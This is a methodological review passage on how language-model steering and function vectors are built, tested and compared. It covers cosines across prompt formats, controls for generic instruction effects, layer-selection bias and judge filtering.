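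They used 250 questions per behaviour to build each vector and recorded activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. These are the cosines between the vectors:

| Prompt types compared | Number of comparisons | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled, with an instruction, examples or both | 3 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four prefilled types | 6 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All three types without a prefilled answer | 3 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
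| All seven types | 21 | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The highest cosines are between vectors from prompt types that share a prefilled answer and also have an instruction, examples or both. The lowest, 0.07, must be between a prefilled type and one that isn't prefilled, because no pair within either group is that low. The random choice of questions is unlikely to explain the differences between prompt types. Braun and colleagues report that, within a prompt type, vectors built from random draws of 200 to 500 questions had cosines above 0.99. Draws that large from one dataset probably share many questions, but the overlap couldn't account for the difference between 0.99 and 0.07.

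The gap between prefilled and other prompts arises because their activations come from different tokens. Without a prefilled answer, the activation comes from the last token before the model answers. The two sides of the subtraction differ in the earlier text, so the difference reflects how that text changes the answer the model is about to give. With a prefilled answer, the activation comes from the answer token itself, and the model has to predict what follows it. In the published example, the text stops at an opening bracket and the letter A, so the next token is almost certainly a closing bracket. The difference therefore depends heavily on which answer the model has just read.

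The plain prefilled type is contrastive activation addition as first published. Adding an instruction or examples to it can change the vector considerably. The 0.25 in the table must be the cosine between the plain prefilled type and one of the other three, since those three have cosines of at least 0.61 with each other.

Despite these differences, the vectors performed similarly. The researchers added each one to the model's activations on 500 new questions, with no instruction or examples in the prompt, and measured how far it shifted the model's preference towards the answer showing the behaviour. Averaged over the 36 behaviours, every prompt type had a positive effect, and no type clearly did best. But on 29% to 43% of individual questions, depending on the prompt type, the preference shifted the wrong way.

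The behaviour affected steering more than the prompt type did. For the six most steerable behaviours, steering shifted answers the wrong way on only 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six least steerable, it did so on about half, and some prompt types had a negative average effect. If one prompt type worked well for a behaviour, the others usually did too, with correlations above 0.8 across behaviours for many pairs of types. Correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and the effects of vectors built from worked examples alone were often negatively correlated with those of the others. Two vectors could therefore have the same average effect but shift answers to different questions.

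Braun concludes that the prompt types give different linear approximations of one behaviour that the model represents non-linearly. The vectors may instead all contain the same useful direction, plus large components specific to each prompt format. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.07 could share a component about a quarter of their length (√0.07 = 0.26), and that component could produce most of the steering effect. Steering with the vectors after removing the shared component would distinguish the two explanations. Braun also notes that the test questions used one fixed format, which may have favoured vectors built in that format.

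Moskvoretskii and colleagues wanted persona vectors from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so a system prompt would not work reliably. They replaced the prompt with a description of a character, such as "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent", and turned each question into a situation that the character faces. The model then continued the text.

For one trait, evil, they also tried dialogues in which Alex speaks next and short stories that the model had to continue. In OLMo-3-7B, the vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories had pairwise cosines below 0.5. These low cosines could reflect the format or the author, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, GPT-5.1 helped to write the dialogues, and a version of Llama with its refusals removed drafted the stories, which the researchers then rewrote.

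Low cosines between formats could also reflect noise. Filtering out responses that were incoherent or did not show the trait left 72% of the pairs from descriptions, but only 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. Vectors built from fewer responses are noisier, which lowers their cosines with other vectors. One could measure this effect by building two vectors from separate halves of the data in a single format. Their cosine would give a ceiling for the comparison between formats.

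Each vector raised the evil score even when the test used another format. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored between 1 and 2 without steering. The description vector raised this by 11.2 points on descriptions, 21.5 on dialogues and 6.7 on stories, and the story vector raised it by 7.7, 25.5 and 5.8. Only the dialogue vector's effect on stories was weak, at 3.7 points (p = 0.064). In a second model, Apertus-8B, the highest score on each test format came from the vector built in that format, so the format-specific part of the vector seems to have affected behaviour at least in that model.

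Vectors extracted with the description format also steered the finished chat model on questions in its own chat template. This is a demanding held-out test because the template, the wording and the model's weights all changed between extraction and testing. The vector from the earliest usable training checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining.

Results are more mixed when the cue in the prompt changes. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* builds vectors with the same aim from four cue formats, labeled Stanford, XML, Unethical and Grader. In Gemma-3 12B, the first three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, even though they came from layers ranging from 12 to 41. The Grader vector aligned with none of them, and the smaller models showed no consistent alignment. Testing only the first three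 formats in the largest model would have suggested that the direction did not depend on the cue.

### Prompts by another author

Having a new author write the instructions removes habits of phrasing that remain when people reword their own. These habits are a particular risk in the persona-vector procedure, because one language model normally writes all the encouraging and discouraging prompts.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested how much steering depends on which model writes the prompts. They built vectors for ten personality traits from prompts written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rebuilt them from prompts written by three smaller Qwen models. They steered Llama 3 8B with each set and scored the results on a personality benchmark. Vectors from Claude's prompts scored 9.60, and those from the Qwen models' prompts scored 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93, in order of decreasing model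 size. The lowest score was still above the 8.39 they report for a simple prompt.

The result suggests that steering does not depend on one author's style, but it doesn't show that the vectors point the same way. Checking that would require the cosines between different authors' vectors, because vectors with very different directions can have similar effects, as in the comparison of prompt types. All four authors also worked within the same pipeline, which asks for five pairs of contrasting system prompts for each trait, so their prompts may share a layout that someone starting from scratch would not have used.

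Changing the judge is a much weaker test than changing who writes the prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model that scores and filters responses. The new vectors had cosine similarities of 0.93 or more with the originals for all four traits they studied. Both judges chose from responses to the same prompts, so the high similarities show only that the choice of judge makes little difference.

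### What vectors pick up from a shared template

Instructions that share a template may have similar vectors even when they ask for different things. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind. The paper trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is used inside another network, to produce a steering vector from an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". One version also reads the request the steered model is answering, through that model's activations.

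Sun and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors and compared them in pairs. With the version that reads the request, vectors for the same concept were very similar, but vectors for different concepts were also somewhat similar, which they attribute to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. With the version that reads only the instruction, vectors for different concepts were much less similar.

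The attribution is plausible, but the two versions differ in more than their input text, and the analysis does not vary the templates separately. Training the hypernetwork to produce good steered text also involves no subtraction, so shared content need not cancel. The finding is therefore most relevant to vectors that contrast an instruction with no instruction, where the template doesn't cancel either.

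Similarity between the vectors for different concepts also didn't make them worse at steering. The version that takes the request as input produced vectors that were more similar across concepts, but on Gemma 2 2B, with instructions from outside the training set, it scored 0.608 out of 2, compared with 0.373 for the other version.

Some template changes alter the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, build one vector from an "I am X" framing, where the model is meant to have the trait, and another from a "You are X" framing, where the model responds to a user who has it. They also subtract the second vector from the first. When the trait is hostility, only the first framing asks the model to be hostile, though both involve hostile behaviour.

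The cosine between these two vectors would test for the vocabulary problem, which paraphrases don't resolve. A cosine close to 1 would mean that the vector mostly represents hostility as a topic, while a low cosine would mean that it depends on who is hostile, which is closer to what a persona vector is supposed to capture. Zhong and Li's subtraction removes whatever the two framings share, including vocabulary and any generic instruction component.

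Context can also change the trait component. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for traits such as assertiveness from a model prompted to play different personas. A trait's vector differs by persona, and the differences are consistent across traits and personas. They are also associated with differences in steering and in how well the vectors detect the trait.

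This finding is hard to reconcile with the simple sum of components. If the persona prompt added a fixed vector to the activations, that vector would cancel in the subtraction and leave the trait vector unchanged. The trait vector does change, so the effect of an instruction must depend on the text around it. A vector that matches the effect of new instructions in the default assistant setting may therefore match less well under a persona prompt, even if the instructions are worded the same.

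### Controls for the generic instruction component

The hold-outs so far all use an instruction for the trait under test. There are four main ways to measure how much of the agreement comes from having any instruction.

A control for a flattery vector might be an unrelated instruction, such as one to use British spelling, padded to the same number of tokens as the flattery instruction and put in the same place. If the activation changes caused by the two instructions have nearly the same cosine with the vector, the vector mostly reflects the presence of an instruction. If the cosine is much lower for the unrelated instruction, the difference is evidence for a trait component. Matching the length matters because a longer prompt could change the activations whatever it says. A passage of plain text of the same length, with no instruction in it, would show whether the effect needs an instruction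 or only extra text.

An instruction for an unrelated trait is a closer match, since it also asks the model to adopt a manner. A high cosine here would mean that the vector contains something common to all role-playing instructions. But traits that sound unrelated may not be. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training in OLMo-3-7B. Feng and colleagues found a positive cosine between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", which belong to different dimensions of the personality model they used. Testing several unrelated traits is therefore safer than testing one.

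**The opposite trait.** An instruction to be bluntly honest should share its generic component with an instruction to flatter and have the reverse trait component. If the two effects are g + t and g − t, and g and t are orthogonal, their cosine is

(‖g‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine is positive when the generic component is longer than the trait component and negative when it is shorter. If the generic component is twice as long, the cosine is 0.6. This only works if each effect is measured against responses to the same question without an instruction. Ideally, each instruction has its own set of baseline responses, to avoid the shared noise described earlier.

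Published cosines between opposite traits don't usually have this form. Feng and colleagues report strongly negative cosines between opposite poles of the same personality dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". They build each vector by subtracting the effect of discouraging prompts from that of encouraging ones, so much of the generic component cancels. A prompt that discourages being outgoing may also read much like one that encourages being solitary. The two vectors would then be nearly the same subtraction with the order reversed, which would almost guarantee a negative cosine.

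Zhong and Li compare behaviour instead, using separate vectors for four pairs of opposite traits, such as hostile and patient. They found that steering with the two vectors in a pair had roughly mirror-image effects on judged hostility and emotional attunement. They argue that their method does not guarantee this agreement, because they extracted each vector independently. The judged behaviour could certainly have come out differently. But each vector also uses prompts for the negative of its trait, so the two vectors are less independent if the prompts against hostility ask for patience.

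Subtracting the average effect of many instructions removes the generic component. If a vector still agrees with new wordings for its own trait afterwards, the agreement is specific to the trait. Otherwise, it came from the generic component. Negative cosines between unrelated traits mean little here, because the subtraction itself forces some of them.

If the traits in the average are all unpleasant, the mean will contain unpleasantness, and subtracting it will remove part of what makes each trait distinctive. Opposing pairs, such as the ten poles that Feng and colleagues used, would largely avoid this because the trait components should cancel within each pair. Researchers should also calculate separate means for the vector and the test prompts, using different questions for each. Otherwise, the same noise enters both sides of the comparison.

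Comparing vectors with random directions doesn't control for any of this. Zhong and Li found absolute cosines of at most 0.042 between their vectors and random ones. In contrast, a persona vector for compliance had a cosine of 0.10 with the direction that marks the default assistant in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 7B. They conclude that the meaningful directions share more structure than expected by chance. But two vectors built from prompts could easily pass this test because they share a generic component, or even a template.

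### The full set of comparisons

These hold-outs and controls are most informative when used together. The table below shows the eight combinations of trait, wording and questions for a vector built by contrasting prompts with and without an instruction. For an unrelated trait, "old wording" means the original sentence with only the trait changed, for example from "You always flatter the user" to "You always tease the user".

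| Trait | Wording | Questions | What the test shares with the vector | What a high cosine would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Old | Old | Everything | Nothing, since it is guaranteed |
| Same | Old | New | Generic, trait and wording components | The instruction has a similar effect on different questions |
| Same | New | Old | Generic, trait and question components | The effect survives rewording, at least on these questions |
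| Same | New | New | Generic and trait components | Different instructions for the trait have a common effect |
| Unrelated | Old | Old | Generic and question components, sentence template | The vector depends little on which trait the instruction names |
| Unrelated | Old | New | Generic component, sentence template | The template or the presence of an instruction dominates |
| Unrelated | New | Old | Generic and question components | The presence of an instruction, or the choice of questions, dominates |
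| Unrelated | New | New | Generic component | The presence of an instruction dominates |

The most useful comparison is between the fourth row and the last, because they differ only in the trait. A cosine of 0.85 in the fourth row is strong evidence for a trait component if the last row's cosine is 0.1, but almost no evidence if it is 0.8. The gap between the second row and the fourth estimates the effect of wording. If the sixth row is well above the last, some of the agreement comes from the sentence template, as Sun and colleagues suspected for their vectors.

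Each study described above fills only part of this table. Braun and colleagues kept the behaviour and the questions fixed and changed the prompt type, which is closest to the third row. Their lowest cosine, 0.07, is more striking because the shared questions should have raised it. The paraphrase tests of programming and tool-calling vectors mostly use new wording for the same target, and their results are more about how often an intervention worked than how directions compare.

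Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest to a full design, with four traits, a fixed template for all of them, separate questions for extraction and evaluation, and three formats. But they built the dialogue and story prompts only for evil, since writing them took considerable human effort. Their results don't show whether the evil vector from stories is closer to the evil vector from descriptions or to an impoliteness vector from stories. Adding dialogue and story prompts for impoliteness would be enough to find out.

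## Choosing layers, responses and strengths after seeing the results

New questions, new wordings and control instructions address text shared between a vector and its test, but not choices the researcher makes after seeing the test scores. Researchers can build a vector at every layer and readout position and add it at any strength, and most studies try many combinations before choosing one. If a paper reports the same scores that were used to choose the combination, the reported agreement will tend to be too high, even when the test prompts share no sentences with the prompts used to build the vector.

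Neuroscientists call this double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) defines it as using the same data to select something and to analyse what was selected. Double dipping distorts a result whenever the reported statistic would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect.

### A clean split that did not help

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The subjects judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers first used all of the scanning runs to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. The classifier identified both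 the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy.

They then repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random data fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, so only the finding about object type was real.

The odd and even runs were separate, as extraction and evaluation questions are in a persona-vector study. The split failed because the researchers had already used both halves to choose which voxels to analyse. Choosing a layer by its test score is the same mistake, but it should bias the result less, because picking one layer out of 32 leaves far less freedom to fit noise than keeping or dropping each voxel in a brain region.

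In 2008, 57 of the 134 brain-scanning papers in five leading journals contained at least one circular analysis. The distortion may often be small, and a paper's main claim may not depend on it, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong.

### How much a search over layers adds

Suppose that each of L layers has a true score, and that the measured score adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The layer with the highest measured score tends to be one whose error happened to be positive. On average, its measured score exceeds its own true score by at most

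σ√(2 ln L)

which is 2.6σ for 32 layers. To derive this, take any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error, and each of those has expected value exp(t²σ²/2). The expected largest error is therefore at most (ln L)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln L)/σ makes this as small as possible.

The bound grows slowly with the number of combinations tried. Trying three readout positions and five strengths at each of the 32 layers gives 480 combinations, but raises the bound only to 3.5σ. Strength matters only when comparing behaviour, since scaling a vector doesn't change its cosine with another vector.

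The actual excess is usually smaller. For 32 layers with equal true scores and independent errors, it is about 2.1σ. But layers are not independent, because each adds to the same residual stream and researchers usually test them all on the same questions. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.65σ. The excess is also smaller if one layer is much better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which layer scores highest.

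*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared choosing a layer by its test score with choosing it on separate validation data, using models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing on the test data raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases it also changed the conclusion about whether an inner layer beat the output layer. The best test score can never be below the output layer's, because the output layer is one of the candidates.

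In language models, neighbouring layers tend to score alike, which limits how much choosing the best layer after seeing the results can inflate its score. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers in each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation. In 9 of 12 models, the chosen layer did worse in a separate test than in the runs used to choose it, as expected when a layer is chosen for its high score. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236, which the paper attributes to the smaller number of test runs.

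For cosines, the wording effect can be much larger than the selection effect. If a layer's cosine has a sampling error of 0.02, choosing the best of 32 layers adds at most 0.05. In the worked example, new wordings lowered the cosine by 0.13 for a vector built from five instructions and by 0.42 for a vector built from one. Testing on more questions reduces σ and therefore the selection effect, but it doesn't reduce the wording effect.

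Selection matters more for behaviour because the scores are noisier. A success rate near one half, measured on 50 questions, has a standard error of 0.07. The best of 32 layers would look 0.15 better than it is if the layers' errors were independent, or about 0.05 better if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

The best layer can also depend on whether the validation prompts reuse the extraction wording. Suppose two shifts with the same wording have a cosine of 0.7 at layer A and 0.6 at layer B, while shifts with different wordings have a cosine of 0.4 at layer A and 0.5 at layer B. This happens if the wording component is larger at layer A. A researcher who validates on new questions but keeps the original instructions will choose layer A, which is worse for instructions outside the extraction set. The validation prompts therefore need new wordings too, and these must differ from the wordings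 in the final test.

### How studies make the choice

Researchers routinely test a steering vector at every layer before choosing one. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) follows Panickssery and colleagues in keeping the layer where the vector has the most balanced effect in the positive and negative directions. This does no harm if the reported effect is measured on questions that were not used to choose the layer.

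*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* describes steering models to mention the cues that influence their answers. At each layer, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) to predict whether a response mentioned the cue. They steered at the layer whose probe had the highest test score, and they call that reported score optimistic. They also list this way of choosing the layer as a limitation, partly because every probe fitted its training data perfectly.

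The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen response that mentions the cue above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. On the graduate-level science questions, the selected probes scored from 0.61 to 0.70 for single cues, with about 140 test responses each. If about half of the responses mention the cue, a useless probe's score has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 32 independent useless probes would score about 0.60. Selection could therefore explain most of the amount by which the lowest scores exceed 0.5, but not most of it for the highest scores.

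The chosen layers also look partly random. For Gemma-3 4B, the layers for the four cues were 3, 32, 33 and 15. Because the layer differs by cue, the cosines between cue vectors mix the effects of cue and layer, as the paper acknowledges. The steering results are less exposed to bias from this choice, because the layers were chosen by the probe's score rather than by the steering effect. Probe score and steering effect were unrelated across the four cues.

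*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from different source texts. Ye, Ran and colleagues built each vector from 16 prompts that they did not use for evaluation. But for each kind of source text, they tried several extraction layers, steering layers and strengths, and reported the best success rate. They acknowledge that these rates may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

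They then repeated the main comparisons with five random splits of the evaluation questions, choosing all three settings on the validation part of each split and scoring them on the rest. The table shows how much better vectors read at the end of a prompt performed than vectors averaged over answers alone. The middle column comes from subtracting the published success rates.

| Model | Gap between best scores on the grid | Gap on held-out questions |
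|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.305 | 0.281 |

The gap shrank by about 8% in each model but remained large. The search covered the same grid for both kinds of source text, so most of the inflation probably cancelled in the subtraction. Some may remain, because success rates near zero vary less between samples than rates near one half, so the weaker source gains less from the search. Part of the drop may also come from choosing the settings on fewer questions, which makes a poor choice more likely. The check supports the comparison between sources, but it doesn't measure how much the search inflated each success rate.

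Other studies avoid the problem from the start, or nearly do. *AmbiSteer* (2026) steers models that read both images and text to handle ambiguous questions better. It chooses layers and strengths on development data. It chooses the layers using vectors built from multiple-choice questions and uses the same layers for vectors built from free-form answers, so any advantage from the choice of layer should go to the multiple-choice vectors.

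*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which applies persona vectors to sycophancy, tunes the strength on half of the questions. For each vector, it picks the strength that moves the sycophancy score furthest from the average of ten random vectors in the expected direction. Picking strengths this way on the test questions would directly favour the hypothesis. However, 12% to 15% of the test questions had also been available for tuning.

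Choosing the readout position raises the same issue if a steering researcher compares the last prompt token with the response average and reports whichever agrees better with prompting. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) discusses a close parallel in neuroscience, where researchers place their analysis window around a feature of the recording after seeing the data. This lets them adapt to differences between experiments, but it also amounts to testing many windows.

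Tuning the steering strength can guarantee that a steered model's score matches a prompted one's. If a researcher raises α until the steered model is as sycophantic as the prompted one, the equal scores are evidence only that some strength was enough. The two models may still make different mistakes or flatter on different questions, which would count against the claim that they behave alike.

### What the judge's filter removes

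In the persona-vector procedure, the researcher also chooses which responses to keep after seeing the judge's scores. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes this kind of filtering, by a criterion tied to the outcome, in its description of circular analysis.

The filter makes sense for building a steering tool, because responses without the trait would dilute the vector. But the result is a record of successful prompting. Suppose that an instruction shifts activations by a vector i in every response, and by a further vector c only when the response shows the trait. Let i and c be orthogonal and of equal length, and let the instruction work 30% of the time. With a baseline of no instruction, the filtered vector is i + c. Its cosines with the instruction's effect are then:

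| Responses in the test | Mean shift | Cosine with the filtered vector |
|---|---|---|
| only those where the instruction worked | i + c | 1 |
| all of them | i + 0.3c | 0.88 |
| only those where it failed | i | 0.71 |

A study that applies the same filter to its test responses will find perfect agreement, even though the instruction usually fails. If the vector is instead built from opposed instructions, i may cancel, and the cosine for the failures could be close to zero.

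The filtered vector therefore gives no information about cases where prompting failed. In those cases, the model's activations may not have moved along the vector at all, or they may have moved as far as in the successful cases without producing the behaviour. Researchers could check by projecting activations from the discarded cases onto the vector, preferably at the last token of the prompt, because activations over the response also reflect the words that led the judge to reject it.

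The filter can discard most of the data. It would leave about one pair in seven from the dialogues of Moskvoretskii and colleagues to support a claim about prompting.

The judge can introduce a further circularity if it also scores the steered text. Suppose it rates long answers as more flattering than they are. The filter will then keep long answers among the responses to prompts that encourage flattery, the vector will make answers longer, and the judge will give them higher flattery scores. Using new questions, new wordings and a layer chosen in advance would not remove this error.

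*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a study of how to choose steering layers, uses GPT-4o-mini both to score behaviour and to filter responses for fluency. It argues that nearby filter thresholds would keep largely the same pairs, but does not test this formally. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also rely on one judge, which they did not check against people or a second model. Their vectors from templated responses, which needed no judge labels, had about the same effect as vectors from judged responses. This suggests that label errors did not produce the steering effect, although the same judge scored the steered answers from both kinds of vector.

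A second judge can test the scoring step. When Ye and colleagues rescored their main outputs with a different model, success rates rose overall, but vectors averaged over answers alone were still the weakest for every steered model.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disputes that double dipping is usually an error. He argues that reusing data is circular only when the same result is the reason for proposing a hypothesis and is then counted as further support for it. Even then, he considers the mistake a theoretical one and denies that it raises the statistical test's false positive rate.

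Rubin argues that the need to adjust a test's threshold depends on what the researcher claims. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 correlations and tests the largest. If the claim is only about that pair of variables, the test has its usual error rate, because the rate describes what would happen if researchers repeatedly tested that same pair. The other 99 matter only if the researcher makes a broader claim that any of them could have supported, and Rubin agrees that the threshold then needs adjusting.

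Under Rubin's argument, a narrow claim about steering needs no correction, such as the claim that the vector at layer 14 agrees with the effect of prompting at layer 14. But researchers usually want to say that steering and prompting coincide in the model, and they would have accepted a high cosine at any layer as evidence. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%, so by Rubin's reasoning the broader claim needs a correction.

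Even the narrow claim can be unreliable when it includes an estimate, such as "the cosine is 0.7". In *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated picking the highest of many noisy measurements and putting an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. When all the candidates had the same true value, the interval contained that value less than 1% of the time. With a strong signal, the interval contained the selected candidate's true value 88.8% of the time, so Rubin's confidence is justified when one candidate is clearly the best.

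In a second simulation, one candidate was better than the others by four standard errors. The ordinary interval contained the true value 93.6% of the time when that candidate was selected, and never when another was. Readers see the interval for layer 14 only because that layer was selected. If it was selected by luck, the interval will mislead them, even though, as Rubin could reply, each interval is correct for a candidate fixed in advance.

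Rubin's criterion also rules out the most common steering case. If a researcher concludes from a high cosine at layer 14 that the model represents the trait there, the same cosine can't also confirm that steering and prompting agree there. The criterion is less strict when the researcher picks the layer by its steering effect and then reports a cosine, because these are different results.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also allow reusing data when the selection and the reported result are inherently independent, but they warn that it is easy to assume this wrongly. Steering effects and cosines may well be related. Braun found that behaviours with more agreement in direction are easier to steer, and if the same holds across layers, the layer that steers best will tend to have a high cosine. Measuring the cosine on prompts that were not used to choose the layer removes the need to assume independence.

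## How the source text changes the vector

A reworded instruction is still an instruction and usually shares vocabulary with the original. Researchers can test a vector more strictly by specifying the same target with a different kind of text. For example, to make a model name a word's opposite, they can ask for antonyms, show it pairs such as "hot" and "cold", or give it a finished answer, with "small" already written after "big". These texts share little except the task, so vectors built from them are less likely to agree than vectors built from two wordings of one request.

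### How researchers make a function vector

Much of the work on this question uses function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built them from demonstrations in five steps:

1. They wrote prompts for a task, each with several solved examples and one new item, and kept those that the model completed correctly.
2. They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream at the last token, and averaged each head's output over the prompts.
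3. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a task. They then ran the model on the shuffled prompt, but replaced one head's output with its average from step 2. The resulting rise in the correct answer's probability is that head's causal score.
4. They averaged the scores over many tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which were 10 of the 448 in a model called GPT-J.
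5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of those heads.

Researchers add this sum, called the function vector, to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt. On six simple tasks, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%, whereas adding the average residual stream from the prompts used to build it gave only 9.5%. The test included only items that the model answers correctly after seeing ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", it raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

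Only step 3 uses the shuffled prompts, and the recipe never subtracts anything from the averages, so a function vector includes whatever the chosen heads output for any prompt with the same layout. This part can be very large. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause-effect pairs, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation from the two types were nearly orthogonal.

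The near-zero cosines don't show whether the model represents the relation differently in the two layouts. If vectors for different relations have a cosine of 0.9 within a layout, the part that differs between relations has only about a tenth of the squared length. Even if that part were identical in both layouts, the cosine across layouts would be about 0.1. Subtracting each layout's average vector would show whether the remaining parts are similar. Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs from one layout into the other and found that the same heads drove the task, so different vectors can come from the same heads.

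The part of the vector that reflects the prompt's layout also affects behaviour. With the query word "salty", the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points instead of favouring "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then instead chose heads whose outputs grouped by relation across layouts. The vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever layout they came from, but had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The two selection methods shared at most 4 of their top 20 heads in any of the four models.

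### Instructions compared with demonstrations

Function vectors originally came only from demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions and compared the two on about 50 simple tasks. Llama-3.1-405B wrote many short and long instructions for each task, based on examples. For each task, Davidson and colleagues kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged each head's output over 100 prompts that the model completed correctly.

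An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they made the uninformative prompts for the causal scores by replacing the instruction with random tokens, a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task, each matched to the original in length and probability. Only the instruction for another task controls for a generic response to instructions, since the other two contain no request. The top heads didn't differ much between these baselines, which suggests that a generic response to instructions had little influence on which heads the procedure selected.

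In the best models, adding the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20% to above 50%. Demonstration vectors did even better in their own test, which uses examples with shuffled answers. Each kind of vector did worse in the other's test, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors.

Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 top heads for each kind of prompt. Demonstrations and instructions shared 7 of the 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. These overlaps are small but much larger than chance would produce. The 3B model has 672 heads and the 8B model has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 and 0.4 heads on average. Even if top heads could come only from the middle third of the layers, the expected overlap would be about 1.8 and 1.2.

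The heads that were in both sets produced different outputs for instructions and demonstrations. Their average outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and demonstrations, although this difference in similarity shrank in later layers. Instructions also relied less heavily on a small number of heads. In the four main models, the average causal score of the top 20 demonstration heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 instruction heads.

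If the two kinds of vector carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues found that it did in every main model except the base Llama-3.1-8B, where the layer they used was a poor fit for the method. In some models, however, a control that added the same vector twice did about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering. The control matched the combination less often when they applied each vector to the other's test or chose the best layer for each model.

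Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads chosen with one kind of prompt and activations recorded with the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones. Accuracy usually fell less when heads chosen with instructions were combined with activations from demonstrations than in the reverse case. They took this to mean that the heads used for instructions play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the heads that matter most for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

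As controls, they built vectors from the heads with the least causal effect and from the heads with the most negative scores. Accuracy stayed at the baseline with the first set and often fell below it with the second. An arbitrary set of heads would therefore not have given the mixed vectors' results.

The causal scores support the asymmetry only in absolute terms. Instruction heads scored 0.003 to 0.004 on demonstrations, and demonstration heads scored 0.001 to 0.003 on instructions. But top heads have larger effects under demonstrations in general. Dividing each score by that of the heads chosen for the prompt type in question reverses the pattern:

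| Model | Instruction heads on demonstrations | Demonstration heads on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25% | 28% |

Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head scores higher under instructions, so larger effects under demonstrations alone do not explain the absolute difference. The evidence for two partly separate mechanisms is stronger than the evidence about which one depends on the other.

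The effects of training are further evidence that demonstrations and instructions work through separate mechanisms. In the OLMo-2 models, demonstration vectors worked at every stage of training, while instruction vectors improved after training on example conversations and again after training on human preferences. Instruction vectors from the fully trained models also steered three of the five base models nearly as well as the trained ones, but had little effect or a slightly negative one in the two Llama-3.2 base models.

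Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two ways of prompting use different, partly overlapping mechanisms, though they say they can't rule out a common representation that function vectors miss. They used short tasks and small models, and ran most conditions with a single random seed.

### Prompts compared with finished answers

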